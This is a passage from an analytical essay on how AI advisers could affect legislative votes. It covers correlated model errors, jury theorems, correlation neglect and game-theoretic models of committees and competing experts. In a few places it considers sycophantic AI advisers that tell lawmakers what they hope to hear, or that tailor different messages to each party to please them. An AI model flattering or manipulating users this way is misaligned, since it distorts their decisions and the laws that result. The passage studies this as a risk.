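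An adviser's mistakes can become the chamber's even if members follow it only some of the time. In the model Karge uses, each member follows an outside opinion leader with probability π and otherwise relies on her own judgement. When the leader is wrong, a member who is right 60 per cent of the time on her own votes correctly with probability 0.6 × (1 − π). If π is above one sixth, that probability is below one half, and a large chamber of such members will nearly always decide wrongly in that case.

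If members follow an adviser as accurate as they are 30 per cent of the time, the 101-member chamber is right 62 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if they always followed the adviser. The adviser's influence would also be hard to detect in the votes. Karge shows that when leader and members are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is π², where π is the probability that a member follows the leader. At the danger point of one sixth, that correlation is less than 0.03.

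The rate at which real people switch to an AI's answer falls in the dangerous range. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When an AI contradicted people's first answer, they switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time overall.

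Suppose the 101 members all take advice in the same way from one AI of the same accuracy. Each member's chance of voting correctly rises from 60 to 68 per cent, but the chamber's chance of reaching the correct decision falls from 98 to 85 per cent, because only 48 per cent of members still vote correctly when the AI is wrong. Anyone who measured only the accuracy of individual members would conclude that the adviser had helped.

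Berger and colleagues also compared this kind of advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI make separate judgements and a second person breaks any tie. The procedure did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

AI help does not necessarily make a group's judgments less varied. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), some participants had AI assistance on the first 15 cases and then worked without it. They were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for people who had never had the AI. Group accuracy rose from 82 to 93 per cent, and the gap between that accuracy and the level expected if members' errors were independent shrank from about 5 points to under 3. The AI seems to have taught these people something they then applied in their own ways. A lawmaker who asks an AI for a verdict just before a vote does not get this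 benefit.

### Two slants on one model

The case for party-tuned advisers rests on the table's lower rows. Two systems built by different people from different material would make different mistakes, and a chamber is better off with two sets of mistakes than with one, provided that some members vote freely. But the cheapest way to build a pair of party advisers is to give one model two sets of instructions, so both versions have learned from the same documents. If those documents leave out the trial in which the subsidy failed, neither version will mention it.

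The figure in the table's last row is 71 per cent with independent advisers. It would be 60 per cent if the two advisers were the same model and always reached the same verdict.

Slant can still help a closely divided chamber. Suppose both advisers read the same evidence, whose strength follows a bell curve, and the model would be right 60 per cent of the time with a neutral bar for approving bills. One party's version sets a lower bar and the other's sets a higher one, far enough apart that they disagree on 37 per cent of bills. Each version alone is slightly worse than the neutral model, at 59 per cent. But the chamber with ten free members is right 68 per cent of the time, up from 60, because when the evidence falls between the two bars, the blocs' votes nearly cancel out and the free members decide.

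This gain disappears if one party has 51 reliable votes, and the chamber is then right 59 per cent of the time. Slant also does not help when the evidence is strongly misleading. Both versions are wrong together on 23 per cent of bills, compared with 16 per cent for two independent advisers.

Opposite slants can do harm even if they average out, because the chamber counts votes instead of averaging its members' beliefs, and the outcome depends on the few members who are close to changing their vote. Suppose the evidence indicates that 45 per cent of the subsidised jobs would be new. Ito's party has 51 members, of whom 45 need the figure to be at least 30 per cent to support the bill and six need it to be at least 50. Berg's party has 50 members, of whom 45 need at least 60 per cent and five need at least 50. If everyone hears the true figure, the bill fails by 56 votes to 45.

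Now suppose the advisers add 10 points for Ito's party and subtract 10 for Berg's, and members believe what they hear. Ito's party hears 55 per cent, Berg's hears 35, and the average across the chamber is still 45. But the extra 10 points are enough for the six demanding members of Ito's party to vote yes, and the bill passes by 51 to 50. The lower figure changes no votes in Berg's party, because its members were already voting no.

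### How often language models err together

Measurements from 2026 suggest that the chamber would recover very little independence even if each member chose a different company's model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families questions about whether one short text follows from another. To express how much independent information the nine provide, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics:

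effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Put 101 models into the formula and the answer is still only 2.5. By the same measure, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8. Across three datasets, the models' majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent voting would have been. When all nine agreed on the main dataset, they were right 91 per cent of the time. Independent judges of that quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

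Several of Kohli's models are now old, but newer ones also tend to get the same questions wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, compared with the roughly 2 per cent expected from the correlations between pairs of models. No method of voting among the 67 answers could get those problems right, because no model gave the right answer. The 5.2 per cent estimate rests on 17 problems, so the true rate could be quite different.

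*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model chose the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

A legislature more often needs forecasts and estimates than answers to test questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in rough numerical estimates. Fifteen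 small models tended to err in the same direction on the same quantities, with correlations of about 0.65 by the more robust measures. Averaging repeated answers from one model removes its random variation but not this shared error.

Buying from rival developers gives uneven protection. Chen found slightly higher correlations within a developer's family of models than across families, 0.53 against 0.46 on a mixed set of questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and by another method it rose slightly. The formula for the chance that both are wrong shows why. If each is wrong with probability e and their errors have correlation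 ρ, it is

e² + ρe(1 − e).

Two advisers whose errors are independent are still both wrong with probability e², so choosing a more accurate adviser may help more than choosing a less closely related one. For two party advisers that are each wrong 40 per cent of the time, cutting the error correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong from 25 to 22 per cent.

Whether advisers make the same mistakes may depend more on what they read than on how they reason. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) compares human forecasters in a large tournament. Pairs with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than pairs with different training. Pairs on the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15 per cent more often than pairs from different teams. The teams may not have formed at random, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it supports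 giving party advisers different archives to search, rather than only different instructions.

### What shared errors do to voting thresholds

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, worked out how such correlations affect a vote. They collected 174,384 approve-or-reject verdicts from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They assume each verdict reflects an underlying score. These scores had an average correlation of about 0.6 between models from different families, which corresponds to roughly 0.4 between the verdicts, close to Kohli's figure. Repeated runs of one model usually gave a correlation near 1.

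With errors like these, a majority never approaches certainty, however many voters there are. If each is right with probability p and the scores have correlation ρ, the chance that a very large majority is wrong settles at

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. For p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.6 this is 37 per cent. So if every member followed a different model, each right 60 per cent of the time, the chamber would be right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 60 if they all followed one and 98 if the models were independent. With models that are right 90 per cent of the time, the figure is 95.

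Legislatures often guard against mistakes by requiring more votes for serious decisions. Under a two-thirds rule, 101 independent members who are each right 60 per cent of the time would almost never pass a bad bill, but they would also pass only 8 per cent of good ones. If they all follow the same adviser, and it is also right 60 per cent of the time, the chamber passes 60 per cent of good bills and 40 per cent of bad ones whether it needs 51 votes or all 101.

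Partial correlation between advisers also makes bad bills much more likely to pass. Suppose a committee of five must be unanimous, and each member's adviser approves a bad bill 25 per cent of the time. Independent advisers would let through one bad bill in a thousand. With a correlation of 0.6 between their scores, they would let through about one in twenty.

Li and Hai find that the best threshold depends most on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In their tests, choosing the threshold on that basis reduced losses by 13 per cent compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for correlated errors brought the reduction to 16 per cent and changed the chosen threshold in about 41 per cent of cases. They show that if advisers' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than approval by a large majority.

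Advisers who err independently often disagree, even when each is usually right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 20 independent advisers, each right 90 per cent of the time, would have at least two on each side in 61 per cent of cases. If a panel disagrees much less often than this, its questions may be easy or its advisers may share errors. In the 101-member chamber, independent members would typically split about 61 to 40. If they passed a difficult bill by 95 to 6 without a whip, it would be worth checking whether they had relied on the same sources.

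### Counting the same advice twice

Shared advice does further damage when members don't realise that they share it. Suppose Ito thinks a bill is equally likely to work or fail, and her AI adviser, which is right 60 per cent of the time, predicts it will work. She should now be 60 per cent sure. Three colleagues then tell her the same thing, but they got it from the same model, so she has learned nothing new. If she counts these as four independent opinions, she will be about 84 per cent sure.

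Economists call this correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* that many people double-count signals that come from a common source. The researchers scored participants on a scale where 0 means fully allowing for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68, and it was still 0.65 when they raised the stakes. In a simpler version of the task, the median was 0, so many people can correct for the overlap when it is easy to see. The overlap is seldom easy to see in a legislature, because members rarely say when they have used AI.

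People also find agreement reassuring when it doesn't make advice more likely to be right. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not its component outputs agreed. Participants who could see that the outputs agreed followed its advice more often and caught fewer of its errors. Agreement among three chatbots may similarly reassure a member who asks them about a bill.

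*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that in two of three tasks, people were 3 or 4 percentage points more accurate with three AI advisers than with one. Five advisers gave no further benefit.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a worker who combines her own evidence with an AI's recommendation. If the AI's evidence overlaps with hers and she ignores the overlap (correlation neglect), a more capable AI can make her less accurate, because she counts the shared evidence twice. Some distrust of the AI can offset this. A sceptical member who discounts all of a chatbot's advice may therefore do better than a colleague who trusts it as much as its accuracy seems to justify.

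Levy and Razin (2015), in *Correlation neglect, voting behaviour and information aggregation*, are more optimistic about elections, concluding that double-counting evidence can help the better policy win under some distributions of preferences. Voters who double-count become surer than they should be, and some then vote on the evidence instead of their political preferences. Suppose a member will defy her party only if she is at least 80 per cent sure that its bill is bad. One adviser that is right 60 per cent of the time can't persuade her, but the same advice counted four times can. This works less well when the whole chamber relies on one source, because the members who defy their parties all vote as that source advises, even when it is wrong.

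### Honest recommendations that make a vote worse

In Condorcet's model, voters don't talk to each other. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks*, Buechel and Mechtenberg (2019) study a model in which some voters privately tell others how to vote. These recommendations can make the group's decision worse, even though everyone in the model wants the same thing and nobody has a reason to lie.

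Suppose a group of nine voters has five experts, each with an independent clue that is right 60 per cent of the time, and four members who know nothing. If only the experts vote, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time. If one expert privately advises the four uninformed voters and they follow her, she controls five of the nine votes, and the group is right only 60 per cent of the time.

A careful follower could work out that she would do better to abstain. Her vote changes the result only when the other four experts have all voted against her adviser. In that case, one clue supports her adviser's side and four oppose it, so her adviser has only a 23 per cent chance of being right. Buechel and Mechtenberg call this reasoning the swing voter's curse, a term from earlier work on uninformed voters.

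The curse doesn't always prevent worse decisions. If two of the experts advise two voters each, the group is right 67 per cent of the time, slightly less than if nobody gave advice. Yet no single voter can improve the result by acting differently, so the practice can persist. The loss doesn't necessarily disappear as such a group grows.

When 189 students in Hamburg played these games for money, those without clues followed the expert's recommendations 52 per cent of the time when one expert advised four people, compared with 80 per cent when four experts advised one person each. But 30 per cent of them followed the single expert every time. Groups voted with the majority of the clues in 69 per cent of rounds with the single expert and in 74 per cent when members could not communicate. This is weak evidence of harm, since the difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level and only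 after adjusting for the chance distribution of the clues.

An AI system that privately advises half a chamber is in the same position as the dominant expert, but with a far larger audience. It may also be much better informed than any member, which would justify some of its influence. The standard rule for combining independent judgements weights each by the logarithm of its odds of being right. Under this rule, an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time should get as much weight as log 9 / log 1.5 = 5.4 members who are each right 60 per cent of the time. An adviser that is right 99 per cent of the time should get as much weight as about 11 such members, but if 50 members follow its advice, it has the weight of 50 votes.

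Advising everyone openly is better than advising some in private, but it also has risks. The group loses nothing if all voters can pool all their clues, as in the debates of the previous section. But if they all hear one expert and don't share their own clues, they may ignore those clues and vote as the expert suggests. *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) found in a voting experiment that expert opinions heard by everyone can both help and harm a collective decision.

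### How accurate advice can hurt every voter

Voters in Buechel and Mechtenberg's study agree on what they want, but an expert can do more harm when interests conflict. Schnakenberg (2015), in *Expert advice to a voting body*, proves that an expert who knows what a proposal would do can sometimes manipulate a vote in a way that lowers every voter's expected welfare.

For example, suppose the 101 members represent three regions, with 34, 34 and 33 seats. Under the wage bill, each member from two of the regions would gain 1, and each member from the third would lose 3. No member knows which region would lose, and all three are equally likely. Each member's expected gain is ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 3 = −⅓, so they all vote no and get 0.

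An expert who wants the bill to pass now tells the chamber which region would lose. The other two regions have a majority and pass it. The same thing happens whichever region is unlucky, so before the expert speaks, every member can expect to lose ⅓. All of them would vote to keep the expert out, even though the expert tells the truth.

Schnakenberg traces the danger to unstable majorities. If a voting rule allows collective preferences to run in a circle, so that option A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it also gives an expert opportunities of this kind.

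AI advisers could produce this result without scheming. If every member has a loyal and perfectly accurate assistant that reports how the bill would affect her own region, two-thirds of the members learn that they would gain, and the bill passes. Every member votes correctly for her own interests, yet members' expected welfare falls. In practice, the two winning regions might compensate the third, or drop the bill in return for similar restraint later. Still, the example shows that shared aims and full disclosure, which work well for a single principal, don't guarantee a good result for a group.

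A later paper, *The downsides of information transmission and voting* (Schnakenberg, 2017), compares ways to limit the problem. Encouraging competition between experts or considering one dimension of a policy at a time doesn't eliminate it. Restricting the expert to a bare endorsement or rejection avoids the worst manipulation while keeping some useful advice. In the three-region case, an expert who wants the bill whatever the facts would always endorse it, so members would ignore the endorsement and keep voting no.

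### When one company advises most of the chamber

If one company supplies most members' advisers, the chamber's accuracy depends on how many members use the company's model as well as on how often the model is right. Suppose members respond to advice as people did in Berger and colleagues' datasets, and the model is right 77 per cent of the time. If all 101 members use it, the chamber is right 85 per cent of the time. If 60 use it and the other 41 judge independently, the chamber is right 94 per cent of the time. Much of that gain would disappear if the 41 used a competitor's model with similar gaps.

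An adviser with its own aims may do more harm in a larger chamber. *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* models majority-rule committees that face one biased persuader. It finds that persuasion typically hurts larger committees more, and that the best size never exceeds five members.

A dominant supplier also links decisions that would otherwise be separate. If its model overestimated employers' honesty, every office would get advice with the same error on the wage bill and on the next three labour bills. An update to the model could shift dozens of votes overnight without any member changing her mind. For now this is more a risk than an observed harm. Spiro looked for signs that errors the models share had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch and found none. But the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated,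 and expert forecasters are probably harder to sway than most people.

A company that advises both parties can send each a different message. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to an adviser with two listeners who make separate choices. When it talks to them privately, the adviser tells each listener as much as it would if the other didn't exist. When it talks to them publicly and cares equally about both choices, it behaves as if it were talking to one person whose bias is the average of theirs.

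Suppose the adviser wants a subsidy rate 30 points lower than Ito does and 30 points higher than Berg does. Both differences exceed the 25-point limit at which cheap talk breaks down, so neither member can learn anything from the adviser in private. If both hear the same answer, the two biases average to zero and the adviser can credibly reveal everything, because a lie that helped with one listener would backfire with the other. Lies can backfire in the same way for members who speak in public. If Berg were only 20 points away, the biases would average 5 points, and the adviser could credibly send three distinct messages.

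Advising members together isn't always better than advising them privately. If both members differ from the adviser in the same direction, answering them together gives it no extra reason to be honest. A member who shares the adviser's aims exactly could learn everything in private. If she has to share its answers with a colleague 30 points away, the average bias is 15 points and she gets only one of two possible answers.

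The argument also assumes that the adviser chooses its words strategically, but the models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment mostly didn't. A company that profits from pleasing each customer has a more ordinary reason to tell Ito and Berg different things. Publishing the answers would at least let them find out that their advice differed.

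## How legislatures get information from committees and opposed experts

Legislatures had to get information from people with their own agendas long before AI advisers existed. Much of this information comes from standing committees, small groups of members that each handle one subject. A committee usually knows more about its bills than the rest of the chamber does, and it often wants something different. How much the chamber learns depends on whether it can rewrite the committee's bill and on who else it hears from.

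Under an *open rule*, the chamber may amend a committee's bill in any way. Under a *closed rule*, it must accept the bill as written or keep the status quo. A majority has to approve the rule first, and Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, asked why a majority would vote to restrict itself. In their *informational committee model*, the chamber can learn more from the committee by giving up its right to amend.

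### Why a closed rule can produce franker bills

The model treats the chamber as a single decision maker. In the wage subsidy example, suppose again that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be right for the chamber. A labour committee always wants a rate b higher than the right rate for the chamber. The current rate is 0.50, which is also the chamber's best guess without advice.

The chamber first chooses a rule and sticks to it. The committee then decides whether to study the question, which takes time and effort for hearings, subpoenas and staff work. Everyone can see whether it did the study, but only the committee learns the result. The committee then proposes a bill, and the chamber infers what it can from the proposal and acts within the rule. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the final rate and the one it wants, and the committee's loss also includes the time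 and effort of any study.

Under an open rule, the chamber can replace the proposed rate with any other, so the bill is only cheap talk. Like Crawford and Sobel's single adviser, the committee can then credibly reveal only a range of rates.

A closed rule changes what the committee can safely reveal. Suppose b is 0.10 and the committee finds that the right rate is 0.30. It proposes 0.40, the rate it wants. The chamber knows the committee's bias, so it can infer that 0.30 is right. Under an open rule, the chamber would cut the rate to 0.30, so the committee would never have proposed a bill that revealed its finding. Under a closed rule, the chamber can choose only 0.40 or 0.50, and it prefers 0.40. The committee gets the rate it wants, so it has no reason to disguise what it found.

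This works less well near the status quo. If the right rate is 0.55, the committee wants 0.65, but the chamber would rather keep 0.50. The committee would therefore be tempted to propose the bill it would have chosen if the right rate were slightly higher. In equilibrium, the chamber keeps 0.50 whenever the right rate is between 0.40 and 0.60. When the right rate is between 0.60 and 0.80, the committee proposes 0.90, and the chamber accepts without knowing where in that range the right rate lies. Above 0.80, the committee's bills again reveal the right rate.

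The next table gives the chamber's expected loss once the committee has done the study. If nobody studies the question, the loss is 0.0833.

| How much higher a rate the committee wants | Open rule | Closed rule: loss from missing information | Closed rule: loss from the committee's slant | Closed rule: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0159 | 0.0007 | 0.0025 | 0.0032 |
| 10 points | 0.0308 | 0.0053 | 0.0100 | 0.0153 |
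| 15 points | 0.0433 | 0.0180 | 0.0225 | 0.0405 |

Under an open rule, the final rate is right on average, however vague the advice. Under a closed rule, it is too high by b on average, which adds b² to the chamber's loss. The chamber accepts this added loss in return for better information. The closed rule cuts the chamber's loss by 80 per cent when the committee wants 5 points more than the chamber does, but by only 6 per cent when it wants 15 points more.

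The benefit fades because the loss from the slant grows with the square of the difference in aims, and because the range of rates over which the committee's bill is uninformative is four times as wide as that difference. By Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas, the open rule becomes better for the chamber when the difference reaches about 16 points, provided that the committee would do the study under either rule.

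### Getting the committee to do the work

A closed rule also gives the committee more reason to study a question, because its findings have more influence on the law. At a difference of 10 points, the study is worth 0.053 to the committee under an open rule and 0.088 under a closed one. If the effort of the study is a loss of 0.07 to the committee, it will study the question only under the closed rule. The chamber's loss is then 0.0153, compared with 0.0833 under the open rule.

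This incentive can justify a closed rule for a committee whose aims differ from the chamber's by slightly more than 16 points. Beyond about 20 points, the chamber never gains from a closed rule. A committee with extreme aims may even put more into expertise than the committee and chamber together gain from it, because knowing the facts lets the committee move policy toward its own aims.

A chamber can also make it easier for a committee to study an issue, or choose members whose aims are closer to its own. Gilligan and Krehbiel describe a case in which the US House did both and also limited amendments. Several sessions in the 1970s had ended without a national energy law, despite wide demand for one. The House set up an Ad Hoc Committee on Energy, gave it special staff, and picked more moderate members than many of the existing energy committees had. It then allowed only the new committee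 to offer amendments, and Congress passed the legislation.

The longer history also fits the model, though it is weak evidence. The House restricted amendments much more often in the late nineteenth century, when the economy was changing quickly and members introduced 81,060 bills in a decade, up from 37,409 twenty years earlier. Greater uncertainty about what laws would do should make informative committees more valuable. But parties were also changing, and more members were making careers in Congress. Gilligan and Krehbiel acknowledge that these causes are hard to separate.

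Gilligan and Krehbiel also acknowledge a problem with the order of events. The House actually votes on the rule for a bill after the committee has reported it. By then, a chamber that has inferred from a bill for 0.40 that the right rate is 0.30 would want to amend the bill after all. A committee that expected this would go back to being vague. They argue that party leaders and the Rules Committee, which drafts the rule for each bill, keep the chamber's side of the bargain because they have long careers and reputations to protect.

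AI advisers could weaken the case for closed rules. If they make studies almost free, committees will need less encouragement to do them. Members who have their own advisers also know more before the committee reports. If those advisers narrow the plausible subsidy rates from the whole range to between 0.25 and 0.75, the open rule becomes better once the committee's and chamber's aims differ by about 8 points instead of about 16, because this threshold shrinks in proportion to the range. For a committee that wants 10 points more than the chamber, the closed rule would have been better before, but the open rule would be better now. This calculation assumes that the advisers leave all members with the same beliefs, which politically tailored ones would not.

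### A committee divided against itself

Real committees have members from more than one party. In 1989 Gilligan and Krehbiel extended their model to two experts with equal and opposite biases who both know the facts and advise the chamber at the same time. Krishna and Morgan (1999) write in *A Model of Expertise* that the closed rule led to the same outcomes as the open rule in this extension, and that the experts reveal nothing in its equilibrium if each one's bias is between 25 and 50 points.

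In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (American Political Science Review, 2019), Battaglini, Lai and colleagues tested the 1989 theory in the laboratory. Participants played a legislature and two committee members with opposing biases. Under the open rule, the legislature could make any decision. Under the closed rule, it chose between one member's proposal and the status quo. The researchers read the theory as predicting a trade-off, in which the closed rule conveys more information and the open rule produces outcomes less slanted toward a committee member.

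The committee members gave useful information despite their biases, and this helped the legislature make better decisions. As the theory predicts, more extreme biases reduced the information the legislature received, and the open rule produced less slanted outcomes. But when biases were milder, the open rule's advantage in distribution outweighed the closed rule's predicted advantage in information. A chamber that gives up amendments to get franker advice may therefore not get the full gain that Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas predict.

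### Why a second expert with the same slant adds nothing

Krishna and Morgan drop the restrictions on amendments in their own model and look only at who gives advice. Two experts know the right rate exactly. They speak publicly, one after the other, and the decision maker then chooses any rate she likes. Everyone knows both experts' biases.

If both experts want a higher rate than the lawmaker does, she can't rely on the lower of their two figures to be the truth. Neither expert could raise the rate by exaggerating alone, but the second hears the first's figure before reporting. If the truth is 0.40 and the first expert reports 0.42, the second repeats 0.42 because he also wants a higher rate. The first expert expects this and exaggerates. Krishna and Morgan prove that two experts who speak once each never reveal everything in equilibrium, whatever their biases.

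In one example, one expert wants a rate 2.5 points higher than the decision maker wants, and the other wants a rate about 11 points higher.

| Whom she consults | Her typical miss (points) |
|---|---|
| Only the expert with the smaller bias | 9.1 |
| Only the expert with the larger bias | 18.2 |
| Both, with neither aware of the other | 9.0 |
| Both in turn, with both affecting her decision | 15.7 |

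When two experts are biased in the same direction, a lawmaker does better to ignore the more biased one than to let both influence her. The less biased expert sends vague messages that each cover a range of possibilities, and the second expert can only lower the boundaries between those ranges. This widens the top range, which was already the least informative. Krishna and Morgan compare this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, because the more biased expert makes the less biased one's advice less precise.

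The result depends on both experts knowing exactly the same facts. Two real experts who lean the same way have usually read different studies, so the second may still add information. Krishna and Morgan deliberately left out such differences to isolate the effect of the experts' strategies.

### How an opponent keeps an expert honest

The result reverses if the experts want to move the decision in opposite directions. Suppose the chamber's median member decides the subsidy rate, and Berg and Ito both know which rate is right for her. Berg speaks first and wants a lower rate than the median member does. Ito speaks second and wants a rate 10 points higher than the median member does.

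The median member follows Berg's figure unless Ito objects. To object, Ito must name a rate at least 20 points (twice her own bias) above Berg's, and the median member then follows her instead.

If the right rate is 0.40, Ito would like 0.50. Suppose Berg truthfully says 0.40. An objection would raise the rate to at least 0.60, which is as far from 0.50 as 0.40 is, so Ito gains nothing by objecting and agrees with him. If Berg says 0.35 instead, Ito can object with 0.55, which is closer to what she wants, and Berg ends up with a rate 0.15 higher than if he had told the truth. He therefore tells the truth, and the median member gets the right rate.

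The arrangement fails near the top of the range. If the right rate is 0.85, the smallest objection to a truthful report would be 1.05, which the median member knows is wrong because the right rate cannot be above 1. Berg's reports are therefore exact only for rates below 0.80. When the right rate is higher, the median member learns only that it is between 0.80 and 1, and chooses 0.90.

| How much higher a rate Ito wants | Typical miss if she hears only Ito | Typical miss if Berg speaks first |
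|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 points | 17.6 | 2.6 |
| 20 points | 24.7 | 7.3 |
| 30 points | 28.9 | 13.4 |
| 50 points | 28.9 | 28.9 |

(Misses are in percentage points of the wage.)

When Ito wants 30 points more, she reveals nothing on her own, but her presence still makes Berg informative. The size of Berg's bias doesn't affect the table. Even if he wanted to abolish the subsidy regardless of the facts, the threat of Ito's objection would keep him truthful over the same range.

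An extreme bias in the second speaker does much more damage. Krishna and Morgan call an expert an extremist if he always prefers the highest possible rate to the right one, or always prefers the lowest, which with these numbers means a bias of at least 50 points. An extremist who wants higher subsidies would object to any figure Berg gave, true or false, so the median member would learn nothing from an objection. If both experts are extremists, no information gets through, which Krishna and Morgan call the crossfire effect.

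The order of speaking therefore matters. In another of their examples, the decision maker learns something when an extremist who wants low rates speaks first and an expert who wants about 33 points more speaks second. She learns nothing when an expert who wants 33 points less speaks first and an extremist who wants high rates speaks second. A chamber that has to hear from an extremist and a moderate on opposite sides should let the moderate speak second.

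The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can produce full revelation when the experts' biases are opposed. The example suggests why. When Ito replies to Berg, the chamber learns every rate below 0.80. If Berg replied to Ito instead, and Berg's bias were also 10 points, the chamber would learn every rate above 0.20. A debate in which each can answer the other could therefore cover the whole range.

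### When two experts with the same slant are better

By contrast, in the model of Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb (2021), *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, the principal prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones. She cannot carry out the task herself or edit the experts' proposals, so she has to choose one of them. Each expert has his own imperfect estimate of the right decision, and they make their proposals at the same time.

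Suppose Ito must adopt one of two draft amendments that each set a subsidy rate. Each drafter's estimate of the right rate is typically off by 10 points, and the two errors are independent. Both drafters want a rate 5 points higher than she does. She knows they exaggerate, so she picks the amendment with the lower rate.

Each drafter realises that she will pick his figure only if it is the lower one. In that case his rival's estimate was higher, so the right rate is probably higher than he first thought. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. If errors follow a bell curve, each drafter adds 5.6 points for this reason, on top of the 5 he adds for his bias.

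The lower of two such estimates is on average 5.6 points too low, which offsets this extra exaggeration. The rate Ito adopts is therefore 5 points too high on average, the same as with one drafter, but it varies less because it draws on two estimates.

| Drafters available | Ito's typical miss (points) |
|---|---|
| One, who wants 5 points more | 11.2 |
| Two, who want 5 points more and 5 points less | 10.7 |
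| Two, who both want 5 points more | 9.7 |

When the drafters are opposed, the one who wants less makes the lower proposal about 96 per cent of the time, so Ito almost never uses what the other drafter knows. Ambrus and colleagues find that she could sometimes do better with strongly opposed drafters by committing to pick the higher proposal occasionally. The drafter who wants more would then exaggerate much less.

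The result differs mainly because the principal must take a whole proposal. Krishna and Morgan's decision maker can choose any rate, so she can reward an objection with exactly the rate that keeps the other expert honest. Ito can't do that if she may only pick one of two drafts. The independent estimates also matter, because they give the second drafter something to add even when he shares the first one's bias.

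A chamber that must choose between two finished bills is in Ito's position, and so is a busy member who asks two chatbots for an amendment and uses one of the answers unchanged. But two AI drafters are unlikely to make independent errors. Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 among models from rival companies on forecasting questions. At that correlation, a second drafter with the same bias would reduce Ito's typical miss only from 11.2 points to 10.8.

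### Party-tuned advisers on both sides

A member who checks her party's assistant against a chatbot from a friendly think tank is like someone consulting two experts with the same bias. Neither chatbot normally sees the other's answer, so she avoids the harm that Krishna and Morgan describe. But the gain in their example is tiny, with the typical miss falling from 9.1 points to 9.0. She may also become overconfident when the two chatbots agree.

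Consulting the other party's assistant would help even if neither system answers strategically. Suppose Ito's system reports 65 per cent new jobs and another tuned to her politics reports 60, when the trial found 45. She can't tell from those two answers that both are slanted. If Berg's system reports 25, she knows that at least one of the systems is wrong and has a reason to look up the trial.

The chamber as a whole is better placed than any single member because it hears both sides and each side can answer the other. In Krishna and Morgan's model, opposed aims make debate informative, so giving each party an adviser that shares its aims need not do damage. But this depends on both speakers knowing the same facts, which sycophantic advisers could undermine.

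Suppose the right rate is 0.40 and Berg truthfully says so. Ito wants 10 points more than the median member, as before, but her adviser has told her what she hoped to hear, that the right rate is 0.45. She now wants 0.55. An objection that leads to 0.60 would get her closer to that than Berg's 0.40, so she objects to a true statement. If the median member still trusts objections, the rate is set at 0.60, and a 5-point error in Ito's private advice has led to a 20-point error in the law.

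A median member who knew this could happen would trust objections less, so Berg would risk less by understating the rate. Advisers can tailor their recommendations without breaking the arrangement, as long as they give both members the same figure. If they tailor the figure, the arrangement can break even when both members argue in good faith.

### Officials who exaggerate to offset a chatbot

Human advisers may also change what they say once they know a lawmaker has a chatbot. Migrow and colleagues' model suggests that officials whose aims differ from a leader's would slant their briefings more if she had another source. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) shows that even an adviser who wants the client to reach the right answer may exaggerate.

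Suppose an official knows that the trial found new jobs for 45 per cent of participants and wants Ito to believe exactly that. Ito's initial estimate is 55 per cent. Her chatbot would tell her 65, which the official can predict by asking a similar chatbot. Ito gives equal weight to her own estimate, the official's figure and the chatbot's figure if she asks for it. The official doesn't know whether she will ask.

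The official's best figure is 45, minus 10 to offset Ito's own optimism, minus a further 20 × Δ to offset the chatbot. If p is the probability that she consults it, then with these equal weights

Δ = p / (2.25 − 1.25p).

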